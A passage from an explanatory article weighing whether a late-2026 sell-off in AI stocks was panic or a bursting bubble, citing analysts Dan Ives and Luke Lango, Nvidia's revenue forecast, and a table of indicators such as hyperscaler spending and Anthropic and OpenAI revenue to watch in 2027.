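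Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, 12% more than in the previous quarter, so its customers had not cut their orders. This is weak evidence against a bust, because long contracts would keep some of this spending going even in one. The lack of large failures is also weak evidence, because they usually come much later, as they did after the dot-com peak. Character.AI went bankrupt in October, but that had more to do with losing its founders to Google in 2024 than with the sell-off.

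### Panic or a bursting bubble

On its page about the study of press coverage, London Business School announced that the bubble was bursting. The strongest support for that view is how investors responded to news. Nvidia's shares fell even though its results beat expectations, which suggests that high current sales no longer reassured investors about future sales. On 4 December the losses were concentrated in AI. More companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell that day, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

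The technology analyst Dan Ives called the November fall a "panic driven sell-off" and advised against selling. He blamed a "perfect storm" that included the election, the backlash against data centres, Huang's exit and the Federal Reserve. Panic is a plausible description of the week to 20 November, when the Dow lost 8% even though most of its companies have little to do with AI. But limits on data centres and higher interest rates can reduce profits, so some of the causes Ives listed are reasons for lower share prices even without panic.

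Nvidia's price at its low supports Ives's view. The company was then worth roughly $3 trillion, or about 12 times its annual profit at the latest quarter's rate. Buyers could earn a good return without further growth, as long as profits held steady. The two sides disagree about whether profits would hold, and Cisco's boom in sales did not last.

Luke Lango, another technology analyst, proposed a simpler test on 1 December. "When bad headlines stop producing new lows, sellers are running out of ammunition," he said, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). Three days later the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.4% on the news about OpenAI and Nvidia but remained 7% above its low. By this test the panic reading was still more likely, although the Dow's long recovery into April 1930 would also have passed.

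### What to watch in 2027

Croucher suggests watching spending plans, free cash flow and the extra interest lenders charge hyperscalers. The accounts of Nvidia and the AI developers would add evidence about demand.

| Figure | Late 2026 | Would point to a bursting | Would point to a passing panic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' capital spending for 2027 | Analysts expect at least $1.1 trillion | Large cuts because of weak demand or lack of finance | Plans hold, or shrink only because of building limits |
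| Hyperscalers' free cash flow | Negative at most of them | Falls further as revenue growth slows | Improves as revenue grows |
| Extra interest on hyperscalers' bonds | Rising with heavy borrowing | Jumps, or buyers refuse new bonds | Steadies while borrowing continues |
| Nvidia's quarterly revenue | Forecast of $130 billion, plus or minus 3% | Below about $126 billion, with a weak forecast | In line or higher |
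| Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing | $1.72 | Keeps falling | Returns to $2.08 or more |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | About $50 billion | Stays flat while rivals also slow | Grows again, or rivals take its customers |

A hyperscaler's free cash flow can be a misleading measure of demand for AI, because the company can increase it by buying fewer chips, which would please its lenders but reduce Nvidia's sales. The revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI is a better measure, provided it comes from customers outside the AI industry.

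If Anthropic's insiders are under a lock-up of the usual length, many more of its shares could reach the market around May 2027. A fall in its share price then might reflect the extra supply as much as any change in what investors expect the company to earn.
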